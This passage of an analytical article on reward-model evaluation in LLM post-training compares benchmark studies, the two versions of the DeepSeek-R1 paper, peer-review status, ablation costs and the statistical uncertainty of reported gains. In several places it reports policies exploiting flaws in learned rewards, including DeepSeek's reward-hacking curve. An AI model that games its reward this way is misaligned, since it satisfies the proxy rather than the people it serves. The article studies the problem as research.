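*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) similarly found that a reward model's accuracy was more closely related to results for best-of-N than for reinforcement learning with PPO. Its experiments start from Llama 3 8B Instruct and compare each reward model's accuracy on RewardBench data with the policy's regret, which is roughly what the policy loses because the reward model isn't perfect. Accuracy was related to regret, but reward models with about the same accuracy could produce policies with very different regret. These results come from a separate group using another policy, which makes the pattern in the RewardBench 2 results more believable.

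Frick and colleagues asked people to judge policies trained with nine well-known reward models. Each reward model scored 16 answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For every prompt, the top-scoring answer became the chosen one and a randomly picked answer became the rejected one. The researchers trained one copy of the Llama model on each set of pairs with DPO, using the same pipeline every time. They then put the trained models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers, and collected 12,190 votes in September 2024.

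| Reward model used | Arena score |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 |
| (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, no further training) | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The best reward model added 38 points, equivalent to winning about 55% of votes against the original model. Four of the nine reward models, including by far the largest, produced no measurable improvement. Frick and colleagues report that, among these reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with slightly worse policies, if anything.

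Frick and colleagues built their own benchmark around 16,038 earlier votes from Chatbot Arena. How often a reward model agreed with those votes was the best predictor of the final ranking, with a reported correlation of 0.77. A reward model's score in its weakest categories predicted the ranking better than its average score did. That makes sense, because a policy can exploit a single weak area even if the reward model is good everywhere else.

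The 0.77 correlation is uncertain because it rests on only nine reward models, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many combinations of measures and categories, and the highest of many noisy correlations tends to overstate the true relationship. The benchmark's prompts, most of the training prompts and the final votes also came from the same website, which favors the benchmark.

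A developer whose users resemble Chatbot Arena's should probably test reward models on Chatbot Arena votes, and one building a medical assistant should test them on medical questions. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not carry over to PPO. Their version of DPO used the reward model only to rank a fixed set of answers, so the spread of the scores couldn't affect training. That made it closer to best-of-16 than to reinforcement learning.

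### When the training data resembles the test

A popular benchmark also becomes less informative as developers tune their reward models to it. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench were less closely related for other developers' reward models than for their own. They suggest that some developers may have tuned their models to the first version. This is plausible, but the models Malik and colleagues trained share a few recipes and range from excellent to deliberately broken, which would make scores on any two benchmarks more closely related.

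Part of Skywork's first preference set overlapped with RewardBench's test prompts. Skywork removed the overlapping pairs and released retrained reward models. On RewardBench 2, which has mostly new prompts, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma version scored 75.8 before retraining and 75.3 after. That difference is within the noise, so removing the pairs doesn't seem to have made the reward model worse in general. The comparison doesn't measure how much the overlap raised its score on the original RewardBench.

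Removing the overlap also doesn't make the test neutral, because the off-topic pairs from OffsetBias still resemble the Focus items. This resemblance can raise a reward model's score even if no prompt appears in both the training data and the benchmark. The model can learn how the benchmark's wrong answers are made and then do less well on the mistakes a policy makes by itself.

Frick and colleagues tested two reward models from Skywork's first generation, and neither improved on the original Llama model. Yet both score above 73 on RewardBench 2, well above the reward models that trained good Tülu policies, so overlap with one benchmark can't fully explain the poor result. The difference between Skywork's training pairs and the everyday requests on Chatbot Arena may matter more.

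### Does Rufus-Air contradict the model-line result?

Chang and colleagues at Amazon trained a policy built on GLM-4.5-Air-Base with a reward model built on Qwen3, against the advice to stay within one model line. GLM and Qwen3 come from different developers and differ far more than Tülu and Llama 3.1 Instruct do, but the policy's win rates on Arena-Hard v2 still clearly rose.

This shows that a reward model from another family can be useful, which is consistent with Malik and colleagues' claim that one from the policy's own line works better. Testing that claim on Rufus-Air would have required a second reward model, trained from a GLM checkpoint on similar preference data. The team compared several sets of prompts but reports no run with another reward model, so a GLM-based one might have produced a larger gain or the same gain.

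The two teams also measured different things. Malik and colleagues averaged nine tasks, which would dilute a gain limited to chat. Outside chat, the scores Chang and colleagues monitored barely changed. A reward model from a different model line from the policy may improve the tone, length and general helpfulness of answers while adding little on tasks with a definite right answer. Weng and colleagues' experiment fits this idea, because their Llama-based scalar reward model improved a Qwen-based policy's writing but not its instruction following.

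The training algorithm may also matter. Rufus-Air used GRPO, which has no value model that could inherit a mismatch. GRPO's score normalization may also have made up for low reward variance, but the report doesn't state whether the RLHF stage divided by the standard deviation. NVIDIA's team also used GRPO to train Qwen3-based policies with a Qwen2.5-based reward model, and saw large gains. If the problem is specific to PPO, it is less of a concern for most current recipes.

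Within the Skywork series, Chang and colleagues' choice also looks better than it does on RewardBench 2 alone. It beat the Llama version in *RMGAP*, although neither benchmark included answers from the GLM policy. The team could have tested the candidates more directly by having people label a few hundred pairs of that policy's own answers, then checking each reward model's accuracy and how far apart it scored the two answers in a pair. Short training runs with the two most promising candidates would then have shown which one improved the policy more. This would have required some new labels, which the team wanted to avoid, but far fewer than training a reward model does.

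## How do the reports differ from peer-reviewed work?

In peer review, a journal or conference sends a paper to independent experts, who criticise it and advise on whether to publish it. Developers release most recipe reports without this review, either on a company website or as preprints, which are papers that no referee has approved yet. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a useful exception because its recipe has both an unreviewed and a peer-reviewed version.

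DeepSeek posted the preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on 22 January 2025. *Nature* published the reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), on 17 September, with a long supplement and a peer review file. Until then, anyone trying to reproduce the model had to guess many of the details. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey from May, describes many such attempts and notes that DeepSeek hadn't released the data or configurations for its SFT and reinforcement learning stages. In January 2026, DeepSeek replaced the preprint with a text close to the *Nature* article, so "the DeepSeek-R1 paper" can now mean two rather different documents.

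### What the *Nature* version added about the reward models

DeepSeek-R1 is best known for learning to reason from verifiable rewards, but its last reinforcement learning stage also used two learned reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* covers both in a single paragraph. The helpfulness model judged only the final summary, the safety model judged the reasoning as well, and the preference pairs resembled those for the earlier DeepSeek-V3. Guo and colleagues fill in much of the rest:

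| Detail | First preprint | *Nature* article and supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data | | 66,000 preference pairs, labelled by DeepSeek-V3 |
| Safety data | | 106,000 prompts, with answers labelled safe or unsafe |
| Loss | | Pairwise for helpfulness, one answer at a time for safety |
| Training settings, both models | | One epoch, batch size 256, learning rate 6e-6 |
| Use of preference rewards | In the last stage, no length given | Only in the final 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps |
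| Evidence of over-optimization | A statement | One training curve |
| Ablation of either reward model | | |

The labelling procedure is now clear enough to copy, except for how the judge's verdicts become numbers. The judging prompt, which DeepSeek printed in the article's supplement, has DeepSeek-V3 write its own answer first, compare both candidates with it, and choose one of five verdicts, ranging from "significantly better" for one answer, through a tie, to "significantly better" for the other. DeepSeek collected four verdicts per pair in random answer orders, averaged them, and kept the pair only if the score difference exceeded 1. If the verdicts count as 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, four verdicts of "slightly better" for the same answer average exactly 1 and the pair is dropped, while three of those and one "significantly better" average 1.25 and the pair is kept. That would make this filter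 stricter than NVIDIA's, which removes only ties. DeepSeek also kept the chosen and rejected answers at similar lengths across the dataset so that the reward model couldn't learn simply to prefer long answers.

With 66,000 pairs and a batch size of 256, DeepSeek's helpfulness model received about 258 updates, if the batch size counts pairs. NVIDIA's 72-billion-parameter reward model received around 320 at a third of DeepSeek's learning rate, so DeepSeek's settings look ordinary. The safety model is more unusual because it learned from single answers rather than pairs, so its scores can have a natural zero.

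The 400-step limit is probably the most valuable addition, because a developer who had read only the first preprint might reasonably have used the learned rewards for the entire stage. If this stage kept the earlier stage's batch of 512 answers per step, the policy generated at most about 205,000 answers during those 400 steps, including some to reasoning problems with verifiable rewards. That's roughly twice as many as in Amazon's RLHF stage and about a quarter as many as in NVIDIA's.

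The new details also make one of the model's best results look a little weaker. Guo and colleagues added scores for each stage of training, and the last stage raised the model's score from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard. An earlier stage, which used reinforcement learning for reasoning, had raised the AlpacaEval score by under 6 points and slightly lowered the Arena-Hard score, so the learned rewards are a likely cause of the big gains. But DeepSeek-V3 labelled the helpfulness pairs using Arena-Hard's judging format, so the reward model learned a standard very close to the one in the test. Nobody could have known this from the first preprint. The overlap can't fully explain the gains, since a different model judged the test and the AlpacaEval score rose even more.

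### What the referees asked for, and what they let through

According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek responded to the referees by toning down language that made the model sound human and clarifying technical details, including the kinds of training data and the model's safety. Several differences between the versions match this account, including the supplement's long safety report, its explanation of how DeepSeek removed test questions from the training data, and its admission that the base model's web data contains many answers written by OpenAI's models.

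Scientific American's account doesn't mention the reward models. The referees may have asked for the figures on them, or DeepSeek may have added them while expanding its methods section for a journal. Peer review shouldn't get credit for every improvement made between January and September, although the prospect of review may have encouraged DeepSeek to disclose more.

Scientific American also quotes one of the referees, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who calls the publication "a very welcome precedent". Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* quotes the view that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand". Both descriptions seem fair by industry standards, though a lot is still missing by the standards of an experimental science.

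Neither reward model has a published accuracy on held-out data. The helpfulness model has DeepSeek-R1's architecture with an added output for the score, but the article doesn't specify which checkpoint supplied its starting weights. It also doesn't identify the models that wrote the 66,000 pairs of answers, so readers can't tell how close the data was to on-policy. DeepSeek released only samples of its reinforcement learning prompts, so outsiders can't retrain the reward models on the same data.

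The only evidence for the 400-step limit is a plot in the supplement. As the helpfulness reward rises over about 700 steps, the policy solves fewer programming problems from Codeforces, a competition site. The plot's scale runs from 0.28 to 0.36, so the fall is at most about 8 percentage points. DeepSeek calls this reward hacking, meaning that the policy exploits flaws in the reward, and the curve does look like over-optimization. But helpfulness scores on general questions weren't meant to measure programming skill, and the policy might have lost some of that skill under any reward that ignored it. The plot also doesn't show that 400 steps is a better limit than 200 or 600.

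Both versions of the DeepSeek-R1 paper report that DeepSeek avoided learned rewards on reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to exploitation. The plot doesn't directly support this, because it shows a reward model for general helpfulness, not one trained to judge reasoning. The decision was still sensible, since maths and code can be checked easily and reliably.

The supplement's table of contents lists only one ablation, which tests the reward for keeping the model's reasoning in one language. DeepSeek ran it on a 7-billion-parameter model and found that the reward kept the language consistent but slightly reduced coding performance. The first preprint mentioned this reduction without giving data, so the longer version lets readers check the claim.

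The closest thing to an ablation of the safety reward is an estimate in the first preprint. DeepSeek-R1 scored 63.7 on Chinese SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, and DeepSeek estimated that it could have scored over 70 without safety training, which made it refuse some questions. The stage-by-stage scores in *Nature* are consistent with this, dropping from 66.9 to 63.7 in the last stage, but that stage included other changes, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the safety reward.

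The referees also missed some smaller problems. One table in the supplement lists 66,000 general prompts covering both helpfulness and harmlessness, while the text below it gives 66,000 for helpfulness and another 12,000 for harmlessness. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained only with verifiable rewards, scores 71.0% on the AIME 2024 maths test in the first preprint and 77.9% in *Nature*, but its score with majority voting is 86.7% in both. The main article doesn't explain the change. A later checkpoint or a different evaluation could account for it, and neither would affect the reward models.

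Referees usually judge a manuscript without rerunning the experiments, and nobody could have expected them to retrain a model with 671 billion parameters. The article has had critics since publication. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, by an AI governance researcher, explains the decision to publish a critical review of the study's methods, ethics and scientific claims.

### Which of the main sources passed peer review?

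Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which have their own referees. A paper with careful tables and a long list of references may not have been peer reviewed. The table gives the peer-review status of some of the sources for the evidence on reward models.

| Document | Publication | Size of the models trained | Preference data | Repeat training runs |
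|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues (InstructGPT) | NeurIPS 2022 | Policies up to 175B | Private | Three seeds for some reward models |
| Gao and colleagues | ICML 2023 | Proxy reward models up to 3B | Labels from a private model | |
| *Llama 2* | Company report | Policies up to 70B | Mostly private | None reported |
| Frick and colleagues | ICLR 2025 | 8B policy | Scores from existing reward models | One run per reward model |
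| Razin and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | Mainly a 2.8B policy | Labels from a public model | Three per reward model |
| Guo and colleagues | *Nature*, 2025 | 671B policy, 37B active per token | Private | None reported |
| Malik and colleagues (RewardBench 2) | Preprint, 2025 | 8B policy, reward models up to 70B | Public | A few reward models |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | Preprint, 2025 | 8B and 14B policies, reward models up to 72B | Public and generated | None reported |
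| Chang and colleagues (Rufus-Air) | Preprint, 2026 | 106B policy, 12B active per token | A public reward model | None reported |
| Raychev and colleagues | Preprint, 2026 | Policies up to 8B | Labels from their own model | One run per setting |

Other studies that passed conference review include *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (both ICLR 2025), the study of over-optimization in DPO-like methods (NeurIPS 2024), and Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's label-smoothing paper (ICML 2024). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* and *MAI-Thinking-1* are company reports. *Chasing the Tail*, *RLBFF*, *RRC* and *Skywork-Reward-V2* look like academic papers but first appeared as preprints. Some of the preprints may have passed review since, or may yet, as DeepSeek's did.

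A paper's source (university or company) and type (controlled study or recipe) don't determine whether it was peer-reviewed. InstructGPT was a company recipe that passed review, while the RewardBench 2 sweep, one of the best controlled studies of reward-model training, came out as a preprint.

### Scale, data and measurement

The reports' clearest advantage is scale. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800 processors for about 198 hours and R1 for about 80 hours more. According to the supplement, training and SFT data preparation took 147,000 processor-hours in total, or $294,000 at rental prices, excluding pretraining of the base model. Rufus-Air's SFT stage alone ran on 512 H200 processors, though Chang and colleagues describe its computing needs as small enough for teams outside the leading companies. Few university groups could afford a run of that size once, let alone repeat it to test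 one choice.

Reports also cover whole pipelines, so they can show how stages affect each other. For example, NVIDIA found that RLHF damaged instruction following and that the next stage repaired it. A study that ran only the RLHF stage from a public checkpoint would have recorded the damage but not the repair.

The reports contain so few ablations partly because training is expensive. Repeating the main training of R1 would cost about $82,000 at the supplement's prices. But repeating only the last 400 steps would cost a fraction of that, and DeepSeek did prepare for the full run with experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model. The supplement's section on costs describes the results of those experiments only as "promising". Publishing them would have cost little, and they might have been more useful to most readers than another benchmark score for the large model.

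Controlled studies can vary one thing at a time because their models are small. Razin and colleagues, for instance, kept a reward model's rankings and shrank only the gaps between its scores, an experiment nobody is likely to run on a commercial model. But most results from controlled studies come from policies with around 8 billion parameters or fewer, public prompts and a single training stage. Some of these findings probably depend on model size. Style affected NVIDIA's small reward models more than its large ones, so a study that uses only small reward models may exaggerate that problem.

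Peer review hasn't made repeated training runs standard. Frick and colleagues trained one policy per reward model, and their paper passed review at ICLR. Guo and colleagues mark some results as statistically significant, which the first preprint didn't do, but their stage-by-stage scores come from one sequence of checkpoints. A significance test on those scores can't show how much they would differ in a second training run.

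Recipe reports and controlled studies also tend to measure different things. A recipe report usually gives the finished policy's scores on a dozen or more benchmarks and little about the reward model itself. A controlled study is more likely to report the reward model's accuracy, how far the policy moved, or a gold score that the policy never trained on. A developer choosing a reward model needs both kinds of measurement, but few documents include both.

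### Openness without review, and review without openness

Chang and colleagues complain that post-training sections often read "more like a system card" than a recipe that others could reproduce. A system card is a developer's description of a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, usually without an explanation of how to build it. They place their own report between a research paper and an engineer's account of experience, and they mark the conclusions that rest on experience instead of full ablations. Few reports do this, and it helps readers tell which advice was tested in experiments.

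In some respects, Chang and colleagues' unreviewed preprint is more open than DeepSeek's *Nature* article. They name the 17 public datasets behind their nine million SFT examples and, for several datasets, the models that generated the answers. Their check for leaked test questions is also more thorough in one way. DeepSeek searched for matching runs of ten words and acknowledges that this can't catch paraphrases. Chang and colleagues also used word matching, but for maths and knowledge tests they compared texts by meaning as well and checked the closest matches by hand, which turned up another 42 cases.

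Outsiders can check a claim when the work is open, but they may not have done so. Peer review means that someone has questioned the claim, though possibly without access to the data. The *Nature* article also relies on unreviewed work for its reward models, which build on the DeepSeek-V3 pipeline. It cites the DeepSeek-V3 report as a preprint, along with its sources for PPO and GRPO.

Some teams publish in both forms, and their work is often the most useful. Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, released Tülu 3 as an open recipe and later presented it at COLM 2025, a conference on language models. The release included the checkpoint from each stage, so Malik and colleagues, several of whom work at Ai2, could train reward models from each one. NVIDIA published the matched comparison of regression and Bradley-Terry losses in a conference paper, *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which gives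 better evidence about the loss than its *Nemotron-Cascade* report does. The report gives better evidence about how a reward model trained partly on HelpSteer2 data behaves in a long recipe, during months of engineering.

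## How far can a result be trusted without full ablations?

Peer review and open data help readers check a claim, but they don't show which choice in a recipe produced a result. Finding that out requires retraining the model with that choice changed, and the number of runs grows quickly as more choices are tested.

### What full ablations would cost

Suppose a developer has five choices to make, each with two options: human or model labels, an SFT or instruct starting model, one epoch or two, a KL penalty or none, and RLHF early or late. Testing every combination takes $2^5 = 32$ settings, or 96 runs with three seeds per setting to show how much results vary by chance. Changing one choice at a time takes only a baseline and five variants, or 18 runs with three seeds each.

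Even 18 runs can be impractical. Chang and colleagues report that the SFT stage of Rufus-Air took about 13 days on 64 machines. Running that stage 18 times on the same machines would take about eight months, and running it 96 times would take more than three years. The RLHF stage used only nine machines. It also comes last, so a team can test its settings from one saved checkpoint, whereas changing the SFT data means rerunning seven later stages.

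Scalar reward models take little compute to train by comparison. Wang and colleagues needed 30 hours for their Bradley-Terry baseline and 864 hours for their policy run. At those rates, training 18 reward models would take about three weeks on one eight-processor machine, and training a policy with each of them would take another 21 months.

Changing one setting at a time takes fewer runs, but it has a serious weakness because it misses interactions. In the sweep by Malik and colleagues, a second epoch on the Tülu pairs raised the score by 3.5 points at a learning rate of 3e-6 but lowered it by 2.7 at 2e-5. A team that had settled on the higher rate and then changed only the number of epochs would have concluded that a second epoch does harm. Reward models and policies interact too. Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model depends on the policy, and they ran the same comparison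 with policies of about 3 billion parameters and with GRPO. The reward model that does best in a test on one policy may therefore not be the best for another.

In a half-fraction design, a standard compromise in statistics, the developer runs 16 of the 32 combinations, chosen so that each option appears in eight runs and each pair of options from different choices appears together in four. The estimated effect of a choice is the average of the eight runs with one option minus the average of the eight with the other. If single runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of $s$, the standard error of that effect is $s\sqrt{1/8 + 1/8} = 0.5s$. Changing one choice at a time, with three runs per configuration, takes two more runs and gives a larger standard error of $s\sqrt{1/3 + 1/3} \approx 0.82s$. The developer can also use the 16 runs to estimate interactions between pairs of choices, provided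 that interactions among three or more are negligible.

Full ablations require a developer to finish many runs with combinations that nobody expects to be good. Most teams are trying to build one model, so they use their compute on their best guess. Even researchers who set out to compare methods limit their runs. Raychev and colleagues varied the type and size of the judge, the size of the policy and the strength of the DPO penalty. These settings allow 200 combinations, but the main comparison uses 16 runs, and they describe their design as "not a full factorial grid".

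### Grades of evidence

Since full ablations are rare, it helps to sort what developers do publish by how well it isolates a cause. From weakest to strongest, the main grades are:

- One released run, which shows that a combination of choices can produce a certain model.
- A before-and-after comparison of a stage, which shows that the model changed during the stage but not which part of the stage changed it.
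- A one-choice comparison on one seed, which isolates the choice but can't rule out a lucky run.
- A sweep with repeated seeds, which measures both the effect and the variation due to chance.
- A repeat by an independent team, which shows whether the result depended on the first team's code, data or habits.

A high grade doesn't make a result relevant. A developer training a model with 100 billion parameters may reasonably care more about one run at that size than about a careful sweep at 3 billion. Here is where six claims about reward models and their use fall on the scale:

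| Claim | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF should come last | The finished Rufus-Air model | One released run |
| RLHF improved Rufus-Air's open-ended answers | Win rates before and after the stage | Before-and-after comparison |
| GRPO works better without dividing by the standard deviation | Two runs of Rufus-Air's search stage | One choice, one seed |
| A second epoch can improve a reward model | Sweep by Malik and colleagues | Between one choice on one seed and a repeated sweep |
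| Low reward variance slows learning | Experiments by Razin and colleagues | Repeated seeds |
| Policies over-optimize learned rewards | Gao and colleagues, then several other teams | Independent repeats |

The claim about stage order gets the lowest grade because nobody has published a matched run with RLHF in another position. Chang and colleagues point out that two later stages left the gains from the reasoning stage almost intact, with GPQA (a test of graduate-level science) going from 73.5 to 73.36. But the checkpoint in between scored 67.9, and the report gives both 71.1 and 73.36 for the later checkpoint. If one model's score can differ by over 2 points between measurements, a change of 0.14 is weak evidence about the order.

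Chang and colleagues state in their introduction that some of their conclusions come from training experience and refer readers to the discussion section, but they don't label each conclusion there. They do say that earlier experiments and the compute budget shaped the stage order, which they describe as "one that worked, not one shown to be optimal". They also didn't try training specialists and merging them, and they stopped the coding-agent stage when its compute ran out, not when the model stopped improving. Because they didn't track one set of benchmarks through every stage, they don't attribute changes between distant stages to any single stage. They don't say whether their conclusions about SFT, prompt filtering and infrastructure come from training experience, so readers have to judge the evidence for those themselves.

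The GRPO claim ranks higher because the two runs differed in only one setting. The run without the division led at every matched evaluation, but these evaluations aren't independent, since a run that gets ahead early by luck may stay ahead. The result is easier to believe because the division magnifies noise when rewards are nearly tied, which is a plausible explanation for it.

Malik and colleagues repeated only a few of the settings in their sweep, although two of the gains from a second epoch were about three times the difference between repeat runs. Razin and colleagues repeated their runs, and their flattened version of ArmoRM isolates the cause very well, though mainly for one small policy.

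Over-optimization is the best-supported finding. Several teams have found it with different policies, judges and training algorithms, in experiments that could have failed to show it. But most of them used another model to measure true quality, so they agree more on whether the problem exists than on how soon human readers would notice it.

### Could chance explain Rufus-Air's gain of 5.99 points?

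The RLHF stage of Rufus-Air raised the model's win rate on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2 from 83.06% to 89.05%. There are 500 of these prompts, plus 250 for creative writing, as *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) confirms. A different set of 500 would have given somewhat different win rates. To estimate how different, treat every prompt as a win or a loss and the two win rates as independent. The standard error of the difference is then

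$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8306 \times 0.1694}{500} + \frac{0.8905 \times 0.1095}{500}} \approx 0.022$$

or about 2.2 points. The gain is 2.7 times as large. If RLHF had no effect, the luck of the prompts would produce a difference of this size less than 1% of the time. The same calculation for creative writing gives a standard error of 4.4 points and a gain of 14.41, or 3.3 times the standard error.

The true sampling error is probably smaller than the calculation above suggests. Both checkpoints answered the same prompts, and a prompt that is difficult for one tends to be difficult for the other, which cancels some of the noise. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* reports an interval of −1.3 to +1.7 points around a score of 86.2 on the hard prompts, which is narrower than the binomial formula would give. Prompt sampling alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the checkpoints.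 However, the calculation's rough 95% range is still wide, from 1.7 to 10.3 points, and it covers only the uncertainty from prompt sampling.

Training results vary with the random seed, and the gain comes from a single RLHF run. Recent measurements differ on how much this matters. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning for code with three seeds and found standard deviations below 0.5 points at 32 billion parameters and about 0.7 to 1.0 at 7 billion. The ranking of the settings stayed the same across seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that fine-tuning runs with different seeds varied about twice as much as the usual sampling error bar suggests.

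These two estimates lead to different conclusions about Rufus-Air. Adding 1 point of seed variation raises the standard error of the gain to 2.4 points, and the 5.99-point gain is still 2.5 times as large. If seed variation is instead twice the final score's sampling error of 1.4 points, the total standard error rises to about 3.6 points and the gain is only 1.7 times as large, which isn't convincing. Neither study trained a chat model against a learned reward, so it is hard to say which estimate fits better. Two more RLHF runs from the same checkpoint would have measured the seed variation directly, with a small fraction of the compute used for SFT.

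The choice of checkpoint may also have raised the reported score. Chang and colleagues released iteration 29 and don't explain why they chose it. They evaluated the policy every five steps, so they would have had about six evaluations by then. Picking the best of six equally good checkpoints, each with 1.4 points of independent noise, would make the winner look about 1.8 points better than it is. The real bias is probably smaller, because neighbouring checkpoints are similar and are evaluated on the same prompts.

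Those regular evaluations used the same Arena-Hard v2 prompts as the final test, with Skywork's reward model as the scorer. The policy never trained on these prompts, but if the developers used the scores to decide when to stop or which training prompts to use, they were partly tuning the recipe to the test. A different judge produced the final win rates, which helps. Reserving half of the hard prompts for the final test would have removed the problem but raised the standard error to about 3.1 points. Monitoring on other prompts would have been better, and the developers already had over 50,000 filtered examples from Arena Human Preference.

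Finally, Chang and colleagues used only one judge, Claude Sonnet 4. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, kept two models' answers to the 500 hard prompts fixed and changed only the judge. Three identical runs with GPT-4.1 gave scores of 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50, so rerunning the same judge moved the score by about a point. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the score by 3.97 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash changed it by only 0.18.

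A stricter judge would probably lower Rufus-Air's scores both before and after RLHF, so the difference between them would change much less than the scores themselves. The difference could change more if the judge gave higher scores for something that RLHF had changed, such as tone or length. A second judge could check this with about 2,000 calls and no further training.

RLHF very likely raised the win rate, since the creative-writing score also rose and most of these problems are modest. But a team that repeated the stage might not see the same 6-point gain.

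### Reward models that differ only in their seed

When a recipe trains its own reward model, that training adds another source of random variation. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured this variation more thoroughly than most in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in their seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size and task.

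The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. At 3 billion parameters, for example, they averaged 69.2% on helpfulness preferences, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, their choices differed more than half the time. This held at every size, for both helpfulness and summarization.

Reward models from other pretraining seeds scored the chosen answers significantly lower than the model that had picked them, which suggests that the models weren't just choosing among equally good answers. RLHF increased the disagreement, especially with a weak KL penalty. The preference data seems to determine how a reward model ranks familiar kinds of answers, while its scores for unfamiliar ones seem to depend partly on chance differences in training.

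One remedy is to combine several reward models. Bradley-Terry scores need an adjustment first, because their arbitrary constants differ between models and make a median or minimum meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty to the loss,

$$\eta\,\big(r(x, y_c) + r(x, y_r)\big)^2$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number. This pulls the two scores in each pair towards opposite sides of zero and so fixes the constant. Combining five reward models worked better than using one, and combining models with different pretraining seeds worked best. The policies still found errors that all five shared, such as a liking for formulaic answers.

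*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward heads (output layers) on the same data, on top of one frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The variance of their scores for the same answer ranged from 3 to 14. If the heads learned from pairs, some of this variance may come from the same undetermined constant, which can differ between heads without affecting any ranking.

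Benchmark scores seem much more stable. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) built a judge's rubrics five times from different samples of HelpSteer3, and the judge's RewardBench 2 score rose by an average of 6.53 points, with a standard deviation of 0.35. This is strong evidence that accuracy improved, but not that the five versions would train equally good policies, since the T5 reward models were also nearly equal in accuracy.

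Yorke found a similar pattern in repeated runs of one judge. A rerun barely moved the average, but it changed the result on 21.2% of prompts between a win, a loss and a tie. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other, so the changes mostly cancelled out. They don't cancel this way when the verdicts are used as preference labels, because each unstable verdict may become a wrong label. Most of the changes were on close calls. A rerun changed 43.4% of the results that were first exact ties, but only about 5% of those with the widest margins. This is a good reason to filter out close calls and to ask a judge several times per pair.

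### What reports should disclose

*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews over 150 studies and reports. Its central question is which part of a recipe deserves credit when a model improves. Li, Zhao and colleagues warn that "optimizer visibility is not causal isolation". The algorithm gets the credit because it is the part everyone can see, but two teams that both report using GRPO can still differ in their prompts, their rewards and the models that wrote their training examples.

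Li and colleagues ask developers to disclose where the prompts came from, who or what wrote the reasoning examples, the reward, the surrounding software and the compute budget. For datasets, they want the mix of sources, the filters, the checks for leaked test questions, and the earlier models and datasets from which the examples descend. They also say that when a model judges the answers, developers should name it and publish its instructions and rubric. Developers who call a problem hard should name the model that had trouble solving it and state how many attempts it had.

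Details such as DeepSeek's labelling prompt and the sources of Skywork's training pairs have already helped explain some high benchmark scores.

However, the review's lists of items to report don't include the number of training runs behind a score or the runs a team discarded, so a developer could fill in every item for a single lucky run. Yorke comes closer to filling this gap, though only for judges, by proposing that evaluators rerun each judge setup unchanged and report how far the average moved and how many individual results changed. Training runs need the same treatment, at least for the small models that teams use to choose their settings.

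It's also easier to disclose training details during a project than afterwards. Raychev and colleagues originally described a limit of 2,048 tokens per story. To their credit, they report that the surviving training script sets it at 1,500 and that they couldn't recover the exact settings for every run.

### What a working recipe does show

Developers can reasonably argue that a pipeline working at scale is evidence for the whole combination of choices. The many readers who only want a good model can copy the entire recipe without knowing which parts matter. A full run also tests the choices together, and choices that each looked good in small separate tests may work badly in combination.

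The evidence is weaker when a reader copies only part of the recipe. Rufus-Air is decent evidence for running its eight stages on GLM-4.5-Air-Base with its data and rewards, but much weaker evidence for adding its RLHF stage to a Llama model.

Agreement between recipes could fill some of the gap, but it counts for less when teams copy one another. As a rough guide, if $k$ measurements have errors with a correlation of $\rho$, their average is as precise as that of

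$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Ten measurements with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8. Copied advice can be worth even less, since a team that trains for one epoch because earlier papers did so, and never tries two, has learned only that one epoch isn't a disaster. Recipes that fail are also less likely to be published, so the visible agreement may be misleading.

Shared components cause a similar problem, since many teams start from Qwen or Llama models and use HelpSteer or Skywork data. *Helping or Herding?* shows that reward models with the same pretraining tend to share errors, so two teams that start from the same model may agree partly because of those errors. Differences between recipes can be more informative. NVIDIA ran RLHF before its reasoning stages and Amazon ran it after them, and both got good models, so a good result doesn't depend on one particular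 order.

### Checks for any report

A reader can make most of these checks in a few minutes:

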